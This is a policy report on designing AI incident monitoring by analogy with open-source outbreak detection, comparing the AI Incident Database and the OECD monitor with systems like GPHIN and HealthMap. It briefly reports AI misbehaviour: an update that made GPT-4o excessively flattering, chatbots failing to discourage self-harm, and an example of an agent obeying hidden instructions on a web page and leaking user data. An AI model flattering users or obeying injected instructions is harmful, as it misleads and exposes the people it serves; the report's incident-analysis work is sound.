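# Designing AI incident monitoring from the record of open-source outbreak detection

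## How outbreaks are detected from open sources, and how AI incidents are recorded today

Event-based surveillance is the search for possible disease outbreaks in material not written for that purpose, such as newspaper articles, broadcasts, social media posts and rumours. Public health agencies have done this over the internet since the 1990s. Since the late 2010s, a handful of organisations have recorded harms involving artificial intelligence in a similar way, mostly from the news. Both groups face patchy coverage, unconfirmed stories and more text than anyone can read. Public health agencies have had some thirty years to work on these problems, and researchers have measured how well their methods perform.

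### Counting cases and scanning the news

Much of what a health agency knows about disease comes from indicator-based surveillance, in which a fixed set of sources, such as clinics and laboratories, reports defined counts on a schedule. For seasonal influenza, the textbook case, a panel of clinics reports each week how many patients came in with fever and a cough. Analysts compare the count with a threshold drawn from earlier years, and the agency declares that the epidemic has begun when the count passes it. Because the clinics and the definition stay the same, the agency can compare counts from week to week and identify a rise.

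Counting finds only what someone decided in advance to count, and it needs working clinics, laboratories and a chain of reporting. Where a country lacks these, counting can be slow to detect anything, according to the External Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021). (Canada's health minister had asked the panel to examine GPHIN, the country's outbreak-detection system.) A government may also hold back a report because it fears for its trade or reputation.

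Event-based surveillance has no case definition and no schedule. At 10:30 p.m. Ottawa time on 30 December 2019, the GPHIN analyst on duty picked up news of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan. The disease did not yet have a name, so no agency could have been counting cases of it. Canadian officials received the news in the next morning's daily report, which cited one article from Agence France-Presse and one from the South China Morning Post. At that stage the news was a signal, meaning an unverified report that may point to something real, rather than an event, which is an occurrence that somebody has verified.

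The panel treats the two methods as complementary. News can reveal an outbreak that fits no category on clinics' reporting forms, but the number of articles about influenza is a poor guide to the number of people who have it.

### From a mailing list to a WHO platform

ProMED began in 1994 as an email list on which expert moderators share and comment on disease reports. That year, television around the world showed pictures of pneumonic plague in Surat, India. Ronald St. John, a Canadian public health official watching from Ottawa, saw the need for a system to monitor online news and send filtered signals to the World Health Organization (WHO) for checking. Health Canada and the WHO started a prototype of this system, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), in 1997 and deployed it in 1999. It covered only English and French articles, and analysts translated anything else by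 hand. By the time of the panel's review, GPHIN was collecting about 7,000 articles a day. Software discarded half, and 11 analysts went through the remaining 3,500.

Two later systems relied more on software. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre started MedISys in 2004, and Harvard University started HealthMap in 2006. *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2014) describes MedISys as fully automated and working in 60 languages, and HealthMap as automated with some human moderation and working in seven. Moderation means that analysts select, translate or check reports before passing them on, as they have always done at ProMED and GPHIN.

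The WHO's platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), dates from 2017. Unlike its predecessors, it pools existing systems and lets national agencies read them in one shared place. GPHIN alone supplied about a fifth of its input in 2021. More than 110 member states and around 30 organisations and networks now use EIOS, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, a reprint of the WHO's October 2025 announcement of version 2.0. The new version, which the EIOS team developed with the Joint Research Centre and a software vendor, adds AI functions and new data sources.

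A change in law made this software matter more. The International Health Regulations are the main international agreement on public health threats, and they bind 196 states. Until 2007, as the External Review Panel explains, the WHO could act only on official information, so it had no formal way to follow up a newspaper report of a strange pneumonia if the government kept quiet. The revised Regulations, adopted in 2005 and in force since 2007, let it investigate on the basis of unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify them. The panel partly credits the revision to GPHIN's monitoring during the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).

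### The five steps of epidemic intelligence

Finding a report is the start of what health agencies call epidemic intelligence, the whole process from a first rumour to a message that somebody can use. The French Institute for Public Health Surveillance set one up in 2002 to catch threats abroad that could reach French people at home or overseas. It formalised the process into five steps, which Barboza and colleagues list.

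1. **Detection.** Analysts gather informal reports of disease, using systems such as ProMED and GPHIN.
2. **Selection.** They apply a set of defined criteria to decide which reports deserve further work.
3. **Validation.** They find out whether the thing happened, by asking a network of contacts and consulting whatever official information exists.
4. **Analysis.** They work out what the verified event means for the people they are responsible for.
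5. **Communication.** They tell those who need to know. The institute's main vehicle was a bulletin that came out every Wednesday and contained verified events only, 132 of them in 2010.

The process also needs a rule for what counts as one event. For their study, Barboza and colleagues defined an event by the disease, whether the cases were human or animal, the country, the province and the month. The number of cases did not matter, so three cases of dengue or three thousand in the same province in June would count as one event.

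GPHIN and HealthMap cover only the early part of epidemic intelligence. Barboza and colleagues stress that such systems supply signals, not events, and that the institute's own staff must work on a signal before it is either classed as an event or discarded. GPHIN likewise makes no risk assessments, and the people whom the Canadian panel interviewed broadly agreed that it provides detection and some initial verification. One analyst detected the Wuhan signal in one evening, but the rest of the process involved two more organisations and took most of a week. On 3 January 2020 Canada's public health agency sent the WHO an official request for more information. On 5 January the WHO posted its first notice about the outbreak on a secure site for national authorities, but it still had too little information to judge the overall risk.

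### Sensitivity, positive predictive value and timeliness

Studies of these systems often use three measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that a region had 50 outbreaks last year and that investigators later compiled a complete list of them. Such an independent list of true events is called a reference record, or gold standard. Two systems were scanning the news at the time. For simplicity, assume that each system produced at most one signal per outbreak.

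| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Signals passed on | 200 | 30 |
| Signals that proved to be true outbreaks | 40 | 24 |
| False signals | 160 | 6 |
| Outbreaks missed | 10 | 26 |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 50 = 80% | 24 of 50 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 200 = 20% | 24 of 30 = 80% |
| Timeliness (median lead over the official report) | 9 days | 2 days |

Sensitivity is the share of true events that a system detects. Positive predictive value is the share of its signals that are true. Timeliness is how early the system detects an event, compared with either the start of the outbreak or the official report. System A misses few events and detects them early, but four in five of its signals are false. That might suit an agency with enough staff to check all 200 signals, but a minister who received them all would soon stop reading them.

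Positive predictive value is easier to obtain than sensitivity, because an agency can work it out by following up its own signals. Measuring sensitivity requires a reference record from another source that includes the outbreaks the system missed. Barboza and colleagues name the lack of accessible data on verified outbreaks as a main obstacle to evaluating this kind of surveillance, and they used the French bulletin as their reference record. In calculating sensitivity, they counted an outbreak as detected only if the system's signal came before the bulletin reported it. A system that found every outbreak a week after the bulletin would have a sensitivity of zero under this definition and 100% if timing were ignored, so a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

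### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, the older of the two main AI monitors, belongs to a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Sean McGregor, who launched the database, is the executive director, and Daniel Atherton is the lead editor. Engineers from the Digital Safety Research Institute, which McGregor helped to start, support the site. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, explains that the founders took their model from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme in computer security. That programme gives every known software flaw a single public identifier, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. The AI Incident Database numbers harms in a similar way.

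Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also search for incidents themselves. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how stories about AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to the local press, which he then searched for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. The database's *About* page lists two incident editors, McGregor and Atherton. Its leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and anonymous submitters, who come next, with 156 combined, so what the database detects depends heavily on what one person reads.

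An entry has two layers. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident ID is the editors' own short account of what happened, to which they attach one or more reports. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, instruct editors to enter the source first, search for an existing record of the same occurrence, and then ask five questions:

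- Is there a specific event?
- Is an AI system identifiable?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Is the evidence adequate?

Editors decide many cases on the causal question of whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. If a company's AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary mistakes in access control, the answer is yes, and they exclude the leak. For the harm question, a made-up legal citation counts if it appears in a court filing, but not if a lawyer catches it in a private draft. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, for example a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. Dangers that have not yet produced an event go into a separate class, "issues".

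The standard for evidence is lower. One source that supports the essential event is enough, although Atherton and McGregor prefer primary documents such as regulators' notices and court filings. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and tags the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system. Later articles, lawsuits and official findings go into the same record.

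An entry in the AI Incident Database can follow the first public news by days or by months, and the editors do not present the collection as an early-warning service. Incident 1825 is a typical small entry. The city government of Toyooka, Japan, announced that an autonomous bus had swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle on 9 November 2026 and hit a stone wall, injuring nobody. The entry was on the database's front page within about a week. Beside it was an entry on a Taiwanese romance scam in which a gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and the report attached to that entry was a news agency story from 2 September.

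The highest incident number in mid-November 2026 was 1828. Editors sometimes merge records, so this is only roughly the number of incidents, but the pace is still clear, with 148 new numbers from May to July and 210 in the next three and a half months.

In the guide, "incident" means an alleged harm or near harm. Atherton and McGregor state that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", which is why its titles so often include "reportedly" and "allegedly". In the vocabulary of outbreak detection, most of these entries are signals that have passed selection but have not been validated. For some entries, a court or regulator has already done the validation by establishing the facts.

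### The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other large monitor, which uses software to do what Atherton and his colleagues do by hand. The OECD's expert group on AI incidents started the project, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure used since November 2024.

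The OECD gets its news from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The OECD calls these groups "events", but this report calls them "news clusters" because nobody has verified them. Every day the OECD's software retrieves the clusters with AI-related tags such as "generative AI" or "self-driving car". A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, processes a summary of each cluster and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an occurrence in which an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an occurrence that could plausibly lead to such harm.

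The models then classify the full text of each article, and the cluster takes the majority label. If the summary was classified as an incident but two of three articles describe a hazard, the cluster becomes a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write the title, the summary and details such as the type and severity of harm. Finally, the software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the collection, and the model checks whether any of them describes the same incident or hazard.

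The pipeline processes news from one to four days earlier, which makes it far quicker than the AI Incident Database. But the OECD warns that articles appearing after the fourth day are likely to become a separate entry. A court case that returns to the news every few months could therefore appear several times, whereas a human editor would add each story to the existing record.

In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's total. Its rate of growth is less certain because the methodology page gives two figures, around 10 entries a day from some 1,000 AI news clusters and, further down, 30 a day. The live list had ten entries dated 10 November, which fits the lower figure, though later runs may have added more for that day. The methodology page also seems out of date in places, since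 the explanations beside live entries use categories, such as "Beneficial Use", that it does not mention.

Much of the difference in size comes from the two monitors' inclusion criteria. One OECD entry from 10 November records a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Another concerns Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres. Both are hazards by the OECD's definition. The AI Incident Database's guide excludes forecasts without an event, and the lobbying story would probably fail its first question. The OECD fairly describes its collection as an "automated media discourse monitor", since it tracks what the press reports and worries about in connection with AI.

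The automatic explanations also don't always agree with the entries they explain. The summary of an item from Hyderabad describes hackers using AI agents, "resulting in significant financial fraud". The explanation below it classes the story as a hazard because no harm has occurred yet, a contradiction that an editor who read both would have noticed.

It is hard to say how often such slips happen. For the text classifier it used before November 2024, the OECD published a precision (positive predictive value) of 89% and a recall (sensitivity) of 90% in a note on its *Event Registry data*. But the test set consisted of sentences that people had labelled, so the 90% is the share of incident-describing sentences that the classifier recognised, and does not show what share of AI incidents in the world the monitor found. The methodology for the current pipeline gives no precision or recall figures.

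### Where the AI monitors stop

Set against the French institute's five steps, the two monitors look like this:

| Step | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Public submissions and editors' own searches | Daily software scan of world news |
| Selection | Editors apply five questions | Language models apply the OECD's definitions |
| Validation | Editors weigh sources and mark doubt in the wording; no routine checking of facts | None |
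| Analysis | Tags and thematic groupings; outside researchers add more | Automatic labels for harm, severity and those affected |
| Communication | Public website, email notices, regular roundups | Public website with search and charts |

Validation is the clearest gap. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the information it republishes, and its majority vote among articles tests whether a label fits the articles, not whether the articles are true. The AI Incident Database's editors do more. They compare sources, and they revise or remove an entry when later reporting undermines it, for example by showing that a supposed deepfake is disputed. But they wait for someone else to publish the correction, whereas the French analysts called their contacts to check reports.

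Analysis of AI incidents is less thorough than analysis in public health. Labelling an entry "economic harm" doesn't establish who is at risk or how badly. Some of the analysis is done outside the monitors by researchers at MIT, who use language models to rate the severity of the AI Incident Database's entries and sort them by type of risk. Rating severity is difficult for people too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers rated the severity of the same ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

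Both monitors publish to everyone, which differs from sending an alert to particular people because they may need to act. Some laws require companies to report serious AI incidents to an authority, but those duties are separate from both monitors.

Not all of this is the monitors' fault. HealthMap does not call health ministries either. The outbreak systems can stop early because agencies like the French institute and the WHO follow up on their signals. Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD describes an organisation that routinely follows up on its entries, asks the developer or deployer whether the story is true, and has the standing to expect an answer. The WHO gained the power to ask governments such questions only in 2007, thirteen years after ProMED sent its first emails.

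## Deciding which AI harms to monitor this way

News scanning finds some kinds of harm much better than others. The WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014), a guide for national health agencies, describes event-based surveillance as a way to get early warning of acute events. Agencies use other methods to follow trends and measure the total burden of a disease. Anyone setting up an AI monitor must similarly choose which harms to look for in the news, and then decide what counts as one case.

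### Why borrow from epidemiology

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that an AI system resembles a pathogen in ways that matter for monitoring. It comes into contact with a population of unknown size. Exposure, the amount of contact that could lead to harm, is hard to measure, and people report only some of the harm that follows. Epidemiologists routinely handle data like these by using standard case definitions and estimating exposure separately from harm.

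Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, that governments deciding whether to intervene on an AI harm can't wait for perfect data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act even though reporting delays and uneven testing ruled out precise estimates in real time. Health agencies therefore sorted the epidemic into phases, such as acceleration, peak and decline, and matched their measures to the phase.

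AI harms are not contagious, but event-based monitoring is not limited to contagious diseases. The WHO's examples of event-based signals include residents' complaints about hundreds of dead fish and press reports of side effects from a slimming drug sold online. The slimming drug case is a close match for an AI harm because it involves a product that has a maker, is sold across borders, and is suspected of hurting some of its users.

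### Where the comparison fails

A laboratory can confirm a suspected case of an infectious disease by finding the pathogen in the patient, but no such test exists for AI harms. Families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of relatives who had confided in a chatbot, sometimes over thousands of messages, alleging that poor safeguards contributed to the harm. To judge causation in such cases, editors of the AI Incident Database have to ask whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, and reasonable editors may disagree.

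The company that built or ran the system usually holds the best evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want, including activity logs and the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Public databases rarely hold any of this. Even the company may not know the cause. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. AI incidents still have one advantage over disease outbreaks, which is that chatbot conversations are often recorded while the spread of an infection from person to person is not, but it is difficult to get access to those records.

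AI products also change while keeping their names. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in about 80% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm when it came out in August 2025, and in about 92% after an update that October. The share of bad answers fell by more than half, but a database that tags both versions "GPT-5" would treat them as one product. A product's behavior can also change when the model doesn't. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone edited its standing instructions. A laboratory can identify a virus variant by sequencing a stored sample, but a journalist with a screenshot usually can't tell which version of an AI product produced it.

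Some people who cause AI harms hide what they do. Governments have also concealed outbreaks, but the patients still go to hospitals, where a doctor may notice something odd. A company tricked by a cloned voice into sending money, however, may never learn that the voice was synthetic.

These differences cause the most problems after detection. Monitors can learn from a newspaper that something may have gone wrong, without a laboratory test or a server log. But AI harms are harder to confirm, attribute and count than most infections.

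### Which harms reach the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. The harm must be detectable. Somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The report must then be picked up for the database and judged to fit the database's scope. Losses compound across the filters, so harms that are slightly less likely to pass each one can be almost absent from the database.

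**Acute and attributable harms** are the best suited to news scanning. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, there are witnesses, the operator's name is on the door and the police write a report. A mandatory count is still better where one exists. The US road safety regulator, which requires companies to report certain crashes, recorded 537 involving automated driving systems in 2024. Abraham and colleagues had only 75 autonomous vehicle incidents to analyse from the AI Incident Database for July 2014 to February 2025. The WHO expects monitoring to progress from scattered reports to routine data. For example, an agency may first learn of heat waves from such reports, and later collect temperatures routinely and set thresholds. News about robotaxis remains useful in countries without a reporting rule, and for events that the official form leaves out.

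**Common or diffuse harms** need surveys or data from the platforms. Sexual deepfakes made without consent are now so common that a population survey can measure them, and one more article adds little. Diffuse harms may not produce any articles at all. If a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes, each applicant sees only a single refusal, so nobody recognises a pattern. Conversations about suicide are private as well as common. The AI Incident Database had 12 entries for 2025 that matched Mengesha and colleagues' definition of a harmful conversation about suicide, while they estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in the United States.

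News can still reveal the first known case of a harm that turns out to be common. Stories about chatbot users' suicides were appearing in 2024, before OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A monitor can reasonably look for new harms of this kind, provided nobody later uses its entries as a count of cases.

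**Deliberate and concealed harms** are the least suited to this kind of monitoring. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out how many large financial organisations suffered data breaches from AI-enabled attacks. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. The yearly breach survey by Verizon, a telecoms company, counted 117 breaches at large financial organisations in the first period and 50 in the second, but the drop probably reflects a change in who contributed data. No source separated the breaches that involved AI from those that did not, and the researchers concluded that they could not classify the trend. A monitor mainly sees attacks that somebody has already exposed, such as a fraud ring after the arrests.

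### What other safety systems collect

Medicine and aviation learn about their failures without relying on newspapers. Medicine mainly uses adverse event reporting, in which a public authority collects specified information from people who are required or allowed to report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, trace the American system to the 1930s, when more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested medicine. A 1938 law made manufacturers show that a drug was safe before selling it, and amendments in 1962 required them to report adverse reactions afterwards. Today manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration, while doctors and patients may choose to.

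Such a system collects reports in a standard form from people who know the product, including reports of events too small to interest a journalist. It can also protect the people who report. Pilots who voluntarily report a safety problem to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receive some immunity from penalties such as a suspended licence, which gives them a reason to describe near misses that would otherwise go unreported.

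Adverse event reporting also has gaps. People under-report even when they have legal protection, and broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Gailmard and colleagues therefore recommend that mandatory AI reporting begin with narrowly defined, severe events, with voluntary reports for milder ones. The laws passed so far are similarly narrow. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting a "serious incident", depending on the harm, and California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so for now the reports may do little to fill the gaps in a public monitor.

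Accident investigators start with a single event and trace its causes. One method in aviation classifies causes at four levels: the unsafe act itself, the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and the organisation. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. For example, an agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions and send its user's private data to a stranger. A news report might establish that the data leaked. An investigator with the logs could find three causes, each requiring a different fix: the developer had not screened incoming text properly, the page was malicious, and the agent had mistaken the page's text for a legitimate instruction.

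An investigation this deep takes time and access, so nobody will do one for each of the thousands of entries in the OECD's monitor. News scanning covers far more incidents, though in much less detail, so one sensible use for it is to find the few worth investigating in depth.

### What counts as a case

Changing the case definition can multiply a count several times over, even for a disease with a good laboratory test. China's health authorities issued seven versions of the case definition for COVID-19 between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The first required a link to Wuhan, four clinical signs and a full genome sequence of the virus. Later versions accepted a simpler test and links to other places, and for a time doctors in Hubei province could count patients based on a chest scan, without a virus test. Tsang, Wu and colleagues estimated in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19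 on the epidemic curve* (2020) that three of the changes multiplied the share of infections counted as cases by 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2. China had confirmed 55,508 cases by 20 February. The figure would have been about 232,000 if the fifth definition had been used from the start and there had been enough tests. Anyone who ignored the changes would have overestimated how fast the epidemic was growing.

Countries were also harder to compare, because 92% of the 25 with the most reported cases departed from the WHO's case definitions, according to *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries*.

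AI monitoring has no common definition from which to depart. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025. The OECD's distinction between incidents, which have led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could, is the most influential. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, the paper that set out these definitions, clarify the boundaries:

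- Harm to health includes psychological harm.
- Misuse counts, whether intentional or not.
- Harm can occur before release, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected work.
- A near miss is a hazard, and so is a risk that could lead to an incident, even if nothing has happened yet.
- A "serious incident" involves harm such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A "disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

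The AI Incident Database, by contrast, counts a near miss as an incident. A scam payment that a bank employee stops in time is therefore an incident there and a hazard in the other collection. Both choices are defensible, but adding the two totals would make little sense.

A definition also has to specify where one case ends and the next begins. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether one model harming many people in the same way counts as one incident or many. The French outbreak analysts grouped disease cases by place and month. Place works badly for a chatbot that people use everywhere at once, and grouping by model version might work better where the version is known. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that merges entries from several databases, follows the AI Incident Database in treating one harmful event or one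 continuous episode, together with its legal aftermath, as one incident. When in doubt, the researchers keep records separate, because a wrong merger erases an incident, while a missed one leaves a duplicate.

### Repairing a vague definition

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts write each definition as a question with four parts: "Among [Subject] that [Opportunity], how many [Risk event] per [Timeframe]?" The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, and the risk event is the harm to be counted in each timeframe. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors frame clinical questions in a similar four-part form.

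Suppose a monitor starts with the definition "incidents caused by self-driving cars in 2025". The table shows what happens to seven invented reports, all published in 2025, as the monitor's editors add one part of the question at a time.

| Report | Vague definition | Subject added | Opportunity added | Risk event added | Timeframe added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Driverless taxi hits a cyclist in Phoenix and breaks her wrist | in | in | in | in | in |
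| B. Car using driver assistance hits a fire engine in Texas | in | out | out | out | out |
| C. Robotaxi's safety driver takes the wheel and dents a parked car ten seconds later in San Francisco | out | out | out | in | in |
| D. Robotaxi blocks an ambulance in Austin, without contact | in | in | in | out | out |
| E. Driverless shuttle hits a wall in Japan | in | in | out | out | out |
| F. Man sues over a robotaxi crash that injured him in Los Angeles in 2024 | in | in | in | in | out |
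| G. The Phoenix cyclist sues the taxi company | in | in | in | part of A | part of A |
| **Count** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The editors define the subject as vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). This excludes report B, because driver assistance is Level 2. They define the opportunity as driving on US public roads, which excludes the Japanese shuttle.

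The risk event is the hardest part to define, because of the word "caused". The editors left out report C under the vague definition because a human was steering. The US regulator's rule avoids judging cause and instead covers any crash where the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it, which can be checked in the vehicle's log. The editors adopt this rule and count crashes that involve injury or property damage, which adds report C and removes the ambulance case. They also treat a lawsuit as part of the crash it concerns, so they merge report G with report A. The timeframe is the calendar year of the crash, regardless of the article's date, so report F moves to 2024.

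The finished question is: "Among vehicles at automation Levels 3 to 5 that drive on US public roads, how many crashes involving injury or property damage occur within 30 seconds of the automated system being in use, per calendar year?" The count has fallen from six to two, and one of the two is new. The new count does not measure fault, since it would include a crash in which another driver hit a robotaxi from behind at a red light.

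Mengesha and colleagues handle the chatbot problem similarly. They count conversations in which a system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which a reader can judge from a transcript, and do not assess whether the chatbot caused a death. A definition can also be too narrow. A question about teenagers' suicide deaths would fully match few entries but partly match many, such as adults' deaths or teenagers' attempts. The researchers treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a reason to broaden the question.

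People can disagree about which database entries match even a carefully worded question. When three people judged whether entries matched a question about autonomous vehicle injuries, their average agreement score was 0.56 out of 1. Four people judging a chatbot question scored 0.68. These tests are small, but they suggest that a monitor should have two people code a sample of its entries before it publishes a count.

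The revised question also excludes the blocked ambulance, the kind of unfamiliar event an early-warning service should notice. Health agencies address this problem by keeping two sets of rules. The WHO's guide applies strict case definitions to indicator-based counts and looser selection criteria to incoming signals, such as how severe the event is, how fast it is spreading and how much is known about its cause. An AI monitor could do the same, leaving the ambulance out of the crash count but keeping it on the list of signals to investigate.

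## Choosing sources and estimating what they miss

A system that scans the news can detect only what journalists report. Newsrooms have fewer staff on Sundays, and they prefer some stories to others. HealthMap's researchers measured how much these patterns affect outbreak alerts, and their study is a good place to start when choosing sources for an AI monitor.

### Outbreak alerts at the weekend

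In *Quantifying the effect of media limitations on outbreak data*, Scales, Zelenev and Brownstein (2013) studied the English-language alerts that HealthMap had marked as "breaking" between June 2008 and May 2011. These alerts reported a new outbreak or a new development in an existing one. They came through two news aggregators, Google News and Moreover, which the researchers analysed separately because Google News leaned towards American outlets and Moreover was more international.

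Two regressions tested whether thin staffing reduced the number of alerts. The first predicted the logarithm of each day's alert count from the day of the week, which gives the percentage difference between, say, a Sunday and a midweek day. The second used weekly totals and marked the weeks that contained any of 15 American, European and religious holidays.

| | Google News | Moreover |
|---|---|---|
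| Saturday | −58% | −40% |
| Sunday | −66% | −47% |
| Monday | −15% | −9% |
| Christmas and New Year weeks | −27% | −20% (not significant) |
| US Thanksgiving week | −34% | −41% |
| US Memorial Day week | no significant change | −36% |

Alerts did not rebound on Mondays, so some weekend news may have been missed permanently. The weekday effect is large and well supported, accounting for about a third of the daily variation in the Google News feed. The holiday results are less certain. With 15 holidays tested in two feeds, one or two results should look significant by chance. Memorial Day is a likely candidate because it occurred only three times in the data and was significant in only one feed.

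The study can't establish whether the reporters were off duty or the health officials who brief them. The people running a monitor also take weekends off. GPHIN's analysts, for example, did not work on Saturdays when the External Review Panel reviewed the system. The first signal from Wuhan came on a Monday between Christmas and New Year, a poor time of year for news-based detection.

The researchers also suspected that a sensational outbreak might crowd out news of others. Because outbreaks don't follow a calendar, they tested this with a different model. It related the weekly number of alerts about other diseases to the number about influenza, cholera, avian influenza or foodborne illness, and allowed for the fact that busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. Only influenza, which included the 2009 swine flu, had a clear effect. When influenza alerts rose by 50%, alerts about other diseases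 fell by about 4% the following week. Only the Google News feed showed this reliably. Estimates from the Moreover feed also showed a fall, but its influenza counts drifted too much for the significance tests to be trusted.

Scales and colleagues call the editorial effect limited because it appeared for only one disease, clearly in only one feed, and was negligible in ordinary weeks. They suggest that Moreover may have been less affected because it drew on a wide range of outlets. But the effect grows with the size of the epidemic. If their model holds for extreme weeks, a tenfold rise in influenza alerts would coincide with about 17% fewer alerts about everything else.

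"Limited" also describes only how much one story displaces another. The researchers worked from HealthMap's own alerts, and a regression on those alerts cannot detect an outbreak that no newspaper ever covers.

An AI monitor can easily copy the weekday correction by comparing a Sunday with earlier Sundays. Crowding out is harder to identify. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some themes take a growing share of coverage, others take a shrinking share, and some come and go. But because shares add up to 100%, a surge in stories about deepfakes lowers the other themes' shares even if journalists write about them as often as before.

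### Depending on one supplier or a few readers

GPHIN bought 84% of its input from Factiva, a news service owned by Dow Jones, for C$1.8 million every two years. Analysts also looked at social media and news aggregators, but the platform didn't capture these automatically. Relying on one supplier is convenient, but the supplier can raise its price or drop regional newspapers. HealthMap had a less visible version of this problem because neither of its aggregators published a list of its sources. The mix of outlets could change without anyone at HealthMap knowing, so a change in the number of alerts might have nothing to do with disease.

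The OECD is in the same position with Event Registry, the platform that supplies its news. Monitors that buy or copy the same feed are also less independent of each other than they look. The AI Incident Database has instead depended for years on a few people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted who had submitted the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Four named individuals had submitted about half of them, and the seven largest submitters, counting all anonymous contributors as one, had submitted more than 70%.

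The database's founders had hoped that the number of reports attached to an incident would show how much interest it attracted, but researchers can't rely on it for that. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the number often shows only that one prolific submitter took an interest.

### How small losses add up

Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates for the six filters between a harm and a database entry, so the table uses invented rates to show how far the losses can compound.

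Suppose that two kinds of harm each happen 1,000 times. The first is a robotaxi injuring a pedestrian in a large American city. The second is a welfare office's fraud-detection software wrongly stopping a family's benefits in a country with little English-language press.

| Filter | Robotaxi: pass rate | Cases left | Benefits: pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: somebody can notice the harm | 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
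| Attribution: somebody recognises an AI failure | 90% | 900 | 40% | 200 |
| Recording: somebody makes a record, and it survives | 100% | 900 | 50% | 100 |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | 90% | 810 | 20% | 20 |
| Capture: the monitor picks up the report | 80% | 648 | 25% | 5 |
| Scope: the report fits the monitor's definition | 100% | 648 | 80% | 4 |

The two harms are equally common, but the monitor has 162 times as many entries about one as about the other. Their pass rates differ by no more than a factor of 4.5 at any single filter.

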